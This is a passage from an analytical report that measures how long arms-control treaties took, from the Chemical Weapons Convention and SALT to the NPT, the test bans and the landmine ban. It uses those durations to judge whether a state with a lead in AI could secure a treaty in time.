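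### From 8 years to 29

Four plausible starting points and three plausible endings give twelve durations for the same convention, here in years.

| Clock starts | Text agreed, September 1992 | Signature, January 1993 | Entry into force, April 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva agenda, August 1968 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| Biological weapons treaty signed, April 1972 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Working group, March 1980 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
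| American draft, April 1984 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 |

Most of the published figures fit in the first two columns. Bennett counted 8 years, from 1984 to the agreed text. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban* explicitly counts from 1980 and gives almost 12 years. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020, counted "some twenty years" from the biological weapons treaty to the text. Bennett's table, however, defines negotiation time as running from the official proposal to adoption, and it lists the first official proposal as a 1968 draft, which would make the total about 24 years.

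Only the last column shows whether a lead would have outlasted the process, because the process isn't finished until the settlement is in force and inspectors are at work. A government starting from nothing in 1968 would have needed a lead of at least 28.7 years. The 8.4-year figure leaves out almost 16 years before the American draft and more than four and a half years after the text was ready. A government that already had a draft as developed as the American one, and a committee authorised to negotiate it, would still have needed a lead of 13 years.

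Building the inspectorate added little to these totals because it overlapped with ratification. A Preparatory Commission first met in The Hague on 8 February 1993 and had recruited trainee inspectors and set up a laboratory by the time the convention took effect.

The chemical weapons talks are an imperfect guide to a technological leader's chances of getting a treaty, because neither superpower had a lead that was about to end. Both had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, according to a fact sheet reproduced by MR Online (2020). A side with a shrinking lead would have had a reason to hurry, while its rival would have had a reason to wait.

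### Other reasons for disagreement

Published durations differ partly because a count can include or exclude the years when talks were suspended. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* describes the chemical ban as having "languished until the 1980s". A historian interested in how much work a treaty required could reasonably leave those years out, but a country with a technological lead has to count them because its rival may be catching up while nobody is negotiating.

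Governments also reuse earlier drafts and ideas. The 1984 draft was new, but American and Soviet officials had discussed challenge inspections and a secretariat in the 1970s. Counting from 1984 leaves out that earlier work. The choice of start date can matter just as much for other treaties. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, Bennett lists an Irish proposal from 1958 and formal talks from 1965.

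Counting from a predecessor treaty makes the process even longer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came 67 years before the agreed text, and NACWC dates serious efforts at chemical disarmament to more than a century ago. Those dates suit a history of attitudes to poison gas, but they are little help in estimating how long a government would need to negotiate a particular ban, since for much of that time nobody was proposing one.

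The end date is also open to dispute. The convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that only four countries had declared stockpiles by early 2001: the United States, Russia, India and South Korea. The American government sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, did not ratify until November 1997. If the Senate had refused, the convention would still have entered into force on 29 April, so its recorded duration would be the same even though the ban would have been much weaker.

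Some negotiation continued after signature. The Preparatory Commission had to settle details that the negotiators had left open, and it failed to settle all of them. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (Walker, 2024) describes one such failure, over the criteria inspectors needed for deciding whether an old, corroded chemical shell was still usable. Governments never agreed on any, so inspectors used criteria that a few member states supplied.

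### Did the draft wait for a political opening?

Bennett argues that governments often have the substance of a treaty ready long before politics allows them to conclude it. He says scientists had worked for decades on verifying a chemical weapons ban, and diplomats used that work to conclude the ban when the Cold War ended. If he is right, the treaty took longer than the work required, and a leader with a draft and a willing rival could finish much faster.

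The chemical weapons talks partly support him. The Soviet Union rejected the American inspection proposals in April 1984. About 40 months later, in August 1987, its policy changed and it offered to accept and even extend them. Before 1980, there were long periods with little organised negotiation in Geneva.

After the Soviet announcement, governments still took another 61 months to agree the text. They used that time to test inspections in chemical plants, argue over how intrusive challenge inspections should be, and settle the disputes about retaliation and trade. The United States was also still changing its position.

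The size of the overstatement depends on what counts as work. The 24 years from the Geneva agenda to the agreed text are almost three times as long as the period from 1984 on, when delegations had a common draft and a mandate to negotiate it, and nearly five times as long as the period after August 1987. But the studies and bilateral talks of the 1970s should also count as work, because negotiators later used the results, so both ratios are too high.

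Bennett claims that individual states had worked on verification for 30 years and cites Walker's 2024 article, but Walker describes the convention there as some 20 years in the making after 1972. Bennett also interviewed Walker, so their accounts are not independent.

A larger problem is that it is easy to say a treaty was waiting for an opening once it has succeeded. For decades, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but they have not started formal negotiations. Nobody can say whether an opening will ever come. Even the chemical weapons negotiators needed an unusual opening, and one interviewee called the outcome "extraordinarily lucky in terms of timing".

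Early preparation leaves a leading state less work to do once its rival is willing to settle, but the state has much less control over when the rival becomes willing. Any estimate of whether a settlement could be concluded before a lead ended should therefore include the time spent waiting for the rival. Working time alone gives a rough lower bound. Even by that measure, the chemical weapons ban took about five years to reach an agreed text and almost ten to enter into force, counting from the Soviet change of policy.

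### The counting rule

The treaty tables below give the dates of first proposal, opening of formal talks, signature, and entry into force. The first proposal is the earliest official proposal for the agreement, or the agreement's first appearance on a negotiating body's agenda if that came earlier. This is close to Simonelli's rule, which counts from the first written proposal. Formal talks open when governments start official meetings on the agreement in the forum that eventually produces the text, even if those meetings have authority only to define the issues. Signature and entry into force are the dates for the agreement as a whole. The tables count intervals in calendar months, so they can differ slightly from a count in days.

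| Chemical Weapons Convention | First proposal | Formal talks open | Signature | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 1968 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Months since the previous date | – | 139 | 154 | 51 |

The whole process took 344 months, of which 154 were negotiation time. Counting formal talks from April 1984, when the conference had a full draft to work from, would cut negotiation time to 105 months and move the other 49 to pre-negotiation, leaving the total unchanged.

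A treaty's negotiating time includes periods when governments suspended talks. It is not counted from an earlier treaty on the same weapon unless that treaty was an earlier version of the same agreement. If a state essential to the bargain ratifies after the treaty enters into force, as Russia did here, its ratification date needs a separate note.

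## Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow

Dozens of governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an AI settlement would depend mainly on two governments. The nearest precedents for it are the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The table applies the same counting rule to six of these agreements. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and SORT for Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

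| Agreement | First proposal | Formal talks open | Signature | Entry into force | Months, talks to signature | Months, signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | January 1964 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 | 5 |
| SALT II | May 1972 | November 1972 | June 1979 | Never | 79 | – |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 73 | 6 |
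| START I | May 1982 | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 109 | 41 |
| SORT | November 2001 | January 2002 | May 2002 | June 2003 | 4 | 13 |
| New START | June 2006 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 | 10 |

Half of these negotiations lasted more than six years. Some of the starting dates are debatable. The INF and START I talks stopped in late 1983 and restarted in a new forum in March 1985. Counted from the restart, they lasted 33 and 76 months. The starting date for SORT is approximate because consultations about cuts that President George W. Bush had already announced gradually became treaty talks.

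### SALT I

In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear weapons and on defences against them. The Soviet Union refused because the United States had more weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. In 1966 and 1967 Washington proposed that neither side deploy missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads (ABMs). Moscow wanted offensive weapons included, Washington agreed, and President Johnson announced the talks on 1 July 1968. The next month Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place.

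Moscow renewed the offer on 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president. His administration then spent nine months preparing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's SALT I documents. A new interagency committee, the Verification Panel, examined whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance, and it met nearly fifty times before the SALT I process ended. Formal talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. They alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, in sessions of several months separated by breaks.

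The delegations first disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union wanted to include American nuclear forces based near its territory, such as those in Western Europe, while the United States wanted to discuss those forces elsewhere. The two arsenals were also hard to compare, and negotiators had no common unit for measuring equality. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes a Soviet force with more and heavier land-based missiles and an American one with more warheads and long-range bombers. The United States also had to defend allies overseas, whereas Soviet allies were close neighbours.

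The second disagreement was over whether to limit defensive and offensive weapons together. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed settling ABMs first and leaving offensive weapons until later. Garrity and Mahan point out in *Nixon and Arms Control* that this would have let Moscow keep building missiles. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused, because the planned American ABM system, Safeguard, was their bargaining chip for a limit on Soviet missiles. They could not be sure of keeping it, since many in Congress did not want to pay for it.

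Kissinger discussed the problem privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971 he offered an ABM agreement in return for a freeze on new land-based missiles. The Soviet leadership agreed in principle by 10 February, and Kissinger expected to finish quickly. But Soviet leaders were then busy with a Communist Party congress, Dobrynin was away for much of the spring, and the Soviet acceptance arrived only in late April. The two men spent part of May negotiating whether a Soviet letter had to contain the word "simultaneously". Nixon announced the bargain on 20 May, 131 days after Kissinger's offer.

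By then the formal talks had lasted 18 months, most of them in deadlock. Working out the details took another 12 months. Kissinger had hoped for a signing at a summit that autumn, but Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did not sign until 26 May 1972. The private channel bypassed the bureaucracy but had drawbacks. Nixon had kept it secret from his secretary of state and his chief SALT negotiator, and after the announcement Soviet delegates in Vienna again argued for finishing the ABM agreement first.

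The delay helped the Soviet Union, which was still adding missiles. Its land-based intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, by some 200 a year, while the American total had not changed since 1967. The Interim Agreement, the five-year part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, froze launchers at roughly their 1972 numbers. The same freeze signed a year earlier would have held the Soviet force to about 200 fewer missiles. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the final count as 2,348 Soviet launchers to 1,710 American ones. The United States also used the time, and by 1972 it had begun deploying missiles that carried several warheads each.

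SALT I avoided the delays common in negotiating on-site inspections, because each side could verify compliance with satellites and other equipment that needed no access to the other's territory. Approval was also quick. The State Department sent the ABM Treaty to the president for submission to the Senate within 15 days of signature, and both SALT I agreements took effect on 3 October 1972.

### SALT II

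Congress objected to the unequal launcher numbers, and on 30 September 1972 it passed a resolution urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with fewer intercontinental weapons than the Soviet Union. The SALT II talks opened that November, and equal numbers were a main American aim. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Brezhnev also dropped the demand to count American weapons based in Europe.

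Signing the treaty took another 55 months. The ceiling limited how many weapons each side could have, but two new types did not fit the categories. The Americans were developing long-range cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union had a new bomber, known in the West as Backfire, which the Americans thought might be able to reach the United States. Croker (2012) describes Backfire as one of the longest-running and most bitter issues in SALT II, though not a major one. It divided officials in Washington as well as the two governments.

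The change of president in 1977 caused further delay. Jimmy Carter wanted lower limits than those agreed at Vladivostok, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT II documents quotes him on "wiping the slate clean". In March 1977 his secretary of state took two proposals to Moscow. One would have made deep cuts, and the other would have kept the Vladivostok numbers and left Backfire and cruise missiles to a later treaty. The Soviet Union rejected both as inconsistent with what Ford had agreed. But the dispute over those two weapons was already two years old when Carter took office, so a second Ford term would not necessarily have produced a quick treaty. The eventual compromise kept the Vladivostok framework and dealt with cruise missiles in a separate protocol lasting about three years.

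Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Nineteen senators wrote to Carter with serious concerns about the treaty. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay its debate, and it never voted. Both governments still said they would observe the treaty's limits, but President Reagan ended the American commitment in May 1986.

SALT II was to run only until the end of 1985, about six and a half years from signature, and had taken slightly longer than that to negotiate. It took longer than the INF Treaty, which had no end date, although Bearce and colleagues found that agreements with an end date are quicker to negotiate.

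### INF and START I

In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to place new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s, mobile missiles that could hit European cities. They also offered to negotiate limits on such missiles before the deployment began. Talks opened in November 1981. The United States proposed that neither side have any of these missiles, which would have required Moscow to scrap missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the cancellation of a planned American deployment. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. The parallel START talks on long-range weapons stopped the following month. Neither set of talks resumed until March 1985.

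Missile defence then held up both treaties. Reagan had launched a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to find ways of destroying missiles in flight, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted limits on it as part of any deal. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two men nearly agreed on very deep cuts, but the talks failed because Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory. Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty ten months later. He kept a version of the condition for long-range weapons until September 1989, and START I took another 22 months.

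Part of the difference came from inspection. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles, so any that inspectors found after the deadline would be a violation. START I let each side keep thousands of warheads, so inspectors had to be able to check how many each permitted missile carried. Negotiators also had to write rules for mobile launchers, bombers and the data broadcast during missile tests. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its soil for decades, and when it accepted them, the United States became warier of having Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The chemical weapons negotiators faced the same problem at the time.

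The INF Treaty took effect at a Reagan–Gorbachev summit in Moscow, six months after it was signed. START I took 41 months because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join the treaty and promise to give up the weapons on their territory. START I took effect in December 1994, once Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

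The Congressional Research Service writes that progress in these talks was often slow and depended on broader relations between the two countries, and that the pace quickened as the Cold War ended. As in the chemical weapons talks, the long negotiating times therefore include years spent waiting for relations to improve, and a country with a shrinking lead would have to count those years.

### Two quick treaties

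SORT took about four months to negotiate. Bush had intended to cut the American arsenal without a treaty, and agreed to one only after Russia insisted. The treaty was roughly 500 words long and had no inspection rules of its own. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012, a cut both governments already expected to make. The United States had given notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002, three weeks after SORT was signed. Russia signed SORT despite that notice, though Moscow had refused for much of the 1980s to separate offensive cuts from missile defence.

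New START is the more useful example, since it had detailed limits and inspections and still took only 11 months. Its predecessor, START I, had already defined a deployed warhead, a launcher and a heavy bomber, and set out how inspectors should count them, so negotiators could amend those definitions instead of inventing new ones. Both governments also had officials and inspectors with 15 years' experience under START I. The negotiators had a deadline too, because START I and the right to inspect were due to expire on 5 December 2009. They missed it by four months, during which no treaty inspections took place.

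It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since all three were present at once. The cuts were also modest, and both presidents wanted a quick success. But the definitions and inspection rules probably saved the most time, because those subjects had taken so long in SALT I, SALT II and START I. The Senate did not match the quick pace of the talks and approved the treaty only in December 2010, after the administration had promised more money for nuclear weapons facilities.

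A first agreement between rivals is unlikely to move that fast. Better comparisons are SALT I, which took 30 months and was the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range arsenals, and the INF Treaty, which took 73 months and was the first between them with extensive on-site inspection. With only one case of each kind, these figures are rough guides. They may be too high for a government that treats a settlement as urgent, since Nixon and Kissinger were also dealing with Vietnam and the opening to China during the SALT I talks. They may also be too low for AI. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos in 1972, but they don't show what a data centre is computing, and Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a definition of the systems they would be limiting.

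Even after the last large political obstacle was gone, these treaties took at least 16 months to enter into force. SALT I took 17 months from the announcement of May 1971, and the INF Treaty took 16 from Gorbachev's concession. SORT took 17 months from the start of talks, and New START took 21. START I, delayed by the Soviet collapse, took 63. These starting points are clear only in hindsight, but even a country whose rival had already agreed on the essentials would have needed a technological lead of about a year and a half.

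Moscow said it was ready to talk in January 1969, and SALT I took effect 45 months later. A country with a technological lead would have needed to keep it for much longer if the count started at that first sign of willingness.

### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021 but allowed one extension of up to five years. The new Biden administration backed that extension on 21 January 2021, its first full day in office, and the two governments completed it within two weeks because they only had to prolong an existing text.

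American and Russian delegations met three times between July 2021 and January 2022 to discuss a replacement for New START, but the talks stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inspections under the treaty, suspended in 2020 because of the pandemic, never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits. Washington formally proposed talks on a successor in September 2023, and Russia declined that December.

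In the autumn of 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called the idea good but never accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries without binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). None of the six agreements in the table is now in force.

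The United States says a new treaty must include China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026). American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, wanted negotiations to start urgently but warned that they would be long and complicated, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

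Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way in any format. The association is an advocacy group and its editorial criticizes Trump throughout, but Ryabkov's statement supports it on this point. By the counting rule used in this report, negotiations on a successor had not begun ten months after the treaty expired.

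### Talks between equals

China's objection to arms limits resembles the Soviet objection to a freeze in 1964. In both cases the state with fewer weapons saw little reason to make its inferiority permanent. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was behind and signed one in 1972, after it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles.

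This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that a truce is easier between close competitors, but it is weak evidence. Moscow had other reasons to negotiate by 1969, including its quarrel with China and the cost of an ABM race, and nobody in 1964 offered it anything like the benefits that Aschenbrenner would offer China. The two refusals do suggest that a rival will reject a leader's proposal to freeze things as they are unless the leader also offers it something else.

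Rough equality made agreement possible, but not quick. Each superpower could destroy the other with or without a treaty, so neither lost much by waiting another year. In Fearon's model, states that lose little without an agreement hold out longer. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI might lose a lot by waiting, and so settle sooner.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much. An agreement that stopped the leader from building its next AI system would require a bigger change in plans than SALT I did, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate.

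## Nuclear, biological and landmine treaties among many states

The United States and the Soviet Union could settle their missile treaties between themselves, but when a treaty is open to every state, more governments can object to it and important ones may stay out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent for his AI bargain, took more than eleven years from the first proposal to entry into force. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was signed three weeks after talks opened.

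### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons, but forbids them to transfer them to anyone else. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear industry. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate on disarmament.

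Ireland started the process in 1958, when it introduced the first of its "Irish Resolutions" at the United Nations, according to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* credits the tenacity of Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, for the versions that the General Assembly adopted in 1959, 1960 and 1961. According to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), experts then worried that the United States would hand nuclear weapons to West Germany and other NATO allies, and few worried about countries such as Iran or North Korea.

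That issue held up the treaty until the end of 1966. The United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles and run jointly by NATO allies. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials saw the force as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own weapons, while it alarmed Soviet leaders. The United States opened private talks with the Soviet Union on non-proliferation in 1962, and soon learned that the Soviets would reject any agreement that permitted the force.

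The fullest record of what followed is a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), compiled for the Johnson administration. The agency led the American side of the talks and often presents other departments as the obstacle, but its history quotes the drafts and dates the meetings. The United States presented a draft treaty on 17 August 1965. It banned transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none, which left room for a jointly controlled force. The Soviet draft of 24 September also banned transfers to groups of states, and any share in owning, controlling or using the weapons.

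Washington still gave priority to the multilateral force. William Foster, the agency's director, had warned that spring that the allies might need another 18 months to two years to agree on it, and that the United States could end up with neither the force nor the treaty. The allies never agreed, and by the summer of 1966 his agency considered the project dead. That autumn the American and Soviet foreign ministers, Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, avoided the remaining dispute by having the treaty list only what it prohibited. Washington could then assure its allies that existing NATO arrangements were legal without asking Moscow to endorse them, and it did not have to publicly abandon the multilateral force. Negotiators tentatively agreed on the two central articles in December 1966.

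The United States had not consulted its allies on the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, publicly attacked Foster, and his government accepted the American interpretation of the two articles only after months of talks.

The next dispute was over safeguards, the inspections meant to show that a civilian nuclear programme is not supplying a military one. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to carry them out. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours already had inspections by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, and feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections meant allies were checking one another. In April 1967 it flatly rejected an American compromise in which the IAEA would verify Euratom's work.

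On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leaving out the safeguards article rather than waiting for it to be settled. A week later the Soviet Union offered a text that allowed states to make agreements with the IAEA jointly, so that Euratom could negotiate for its members. The Euratom states took until 27 October to agree on their own principles, and the argument over the article's first sentence lasted into December. The two governments presented a complete draft in January 1968, 13 months after settling the central articles.

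The Soviets had been willing to leave out safeguards. The Americans insisted on them, partly because the Senate might have rejected the treaty without them, so much of those 13 months was spent negotiating inspection. Late in 1967, some senior State Department officials proposed settling for voluntary safeguards to avoid straining relations with West Germany and Italy.

The treaty's duration was a smaller dispute. Neither 1965 draft had an end date, and the Italians, West Germans and Japanese objected to giving up nuclear weapons forever while others kept theirs. The final text set an initial term of 25 years, according to UC San Diego's *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements*. When that term ran out in 1995, the members made the treaty permanent. The dispute over duration ran alongside the one over safeguards and probably added little time. The superpowers avoided further delay by keeping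 some demands out of the text or weakening them. Eight nonaligned countries wanted the treaty tied to concrete disarmament, and got a promise to negotiate in good faith. A separate Security Council resolution addressed requests for protection against nuclear attack.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, less than six months after the superpowers had a complete text. By late May, a United Nations General Assembly committee had debated it for close to five weeks, and more than seventy delegations had taken part, according to *First Committee, 1576th Meeting*. The treaty entered into force in March 1970. France and China did not join until 1992, and India has never joined. Lottaz and Iwama, in a book on the neutral countries' part in the talks, treat the ten years from the first Irish resolution to signature as a single process. Three states had nuclear weapons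 when that process began, and five had them when it ended, because France tested its first in 1960 and China in 1964.

### Two test bans

The Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The ban was part of a package that included closing all foreign military bases, which Washington would not consider, but public fear of radioactive fallout sustained interest in a ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on 31 October and stopped testing while they negotiated.

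The talks failed over underground tests. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed. By April 1963 the two sides had narrowed their difference to a few inspections a year. The British and Americans asked for seven, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

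On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspectors. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer to allow inspections at the first meeting, and the American and British envoys saw no point in arguing. They initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. Kimball and Boese count ten days of negotiation, the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 12 days, and ADST (2016) counts 21 days to the signing on 5 August. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

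The envoys who negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in 1963 had earlier proposals to work from. The United States had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and a British and American draft had existed since August 1962. Moscow rejected the idea each time, so the lack of inspections cannot fully explain why it accepted in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given the American and Soviet governments a reason to ease tensions. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, also thought that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist movement, by making it the only country to refuse.

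The quickly negotiated treaty let nuclear testing continue underground for three more decades. Kennedy had promised the military an aggressive underground programme in return for its support. With the fallout largely gone, the public also pressed less hard for a complete ban. France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

A complete ban on nuclear tests came only after the Cold War. The Conference on Disarmament opened negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994. India blocked consensus in 1996, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Bennett notes that governments increasingly use the Assembly to bypass the deadlocked conference. The talks took 32 months and produced a treaty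 with on-site inspections and a worldwide monitoring network.

The treaty has still not entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Armenpress' *Putin revokes ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes them as the states in the talks that had power or research reactors at the time. The rule was meant to bring in every state that might build a bomb. It also gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, whose objection the treaty's supporters had just bypassed.

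In September 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect had not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which adds that Moscow cited the American failure to ratify as its reason for revoking.

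Most states have acted as though the test ban were in force. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. It is unclear how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before anyone drafted it. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, so inspectors cannot check President Trump's recent accusation that Russia and China have been testing, which both countries deny. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

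### Biological weapons and landmines

In August 1968, as the Geneva committee was taking up chemical and biological weapons, Britain proposed dealing with the biological ones separately. It presented a draft treaty in July 1969, and President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both kinds until March 1971. The superpowers presented identical drafts that August, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It entered into force in March 1975.

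The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, one of those five, built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Governments later negotiated a protocol to add verification, but the United States rejected it in 2001, 29 years after the convention was signed.

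The landmine convention was quick for a different reason, which was that its negotiators did not need consensus. In the spring of 1996 a conference that worked by consensus had agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to sign one in Ottawa before the end of 1997. Official talks on a draft began in Vienna in February 1997, and delegates finished the text in Oslo in September under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. They refused a US request for an exception for its mines in Korea. In December, 14 months after the invitation, more than 120 states signed, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

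Bennett distinguishes treaties in which states trade concessions, such as those on strategic weapons, from treaties in which they work on a shared problem, which include most humanitarian treaties. In his account, a treaty that works by stigmatizing a weapon needs as many members as possible, and small states can lead it. But a ban that the countries with the largest armies have not joined is vulnerable when members feel threatened by one of those countries. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention.

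### What made a treaty quick

The same counting rule applies to all five treaties in the table. NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, PTBT and CTBT are the partial and comprehensive test bans, and BWC is the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Treaty | First proposal | Formal talks open | Signature | Entry into force | Months, proposal to talks | Months, talks to signature | Months, signature to force |
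|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 82 | 35 | 20 |
| PTBT | April 1959 | July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 51 | 1 | 2 |
| BWC | August 1968 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 11 | 33 | 35 |
| CTBT | May 1955 | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 464 | 32 | – |
| Landmine convention | October 1996 | February 1997 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

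For the NPT and the BWC, formal talks are counted from the first draft treaty put before the Geneva committee. The committee had discussed the spread of nuclear weapons since January 1964, and counting from then would raise the NPT's negotiation time to 54 months. The PTBT's figure is one month because the Moscow meeting is counted as a new forum. Counting from the Geneva test-ban talks of October 1958 would raise it to 58 months.

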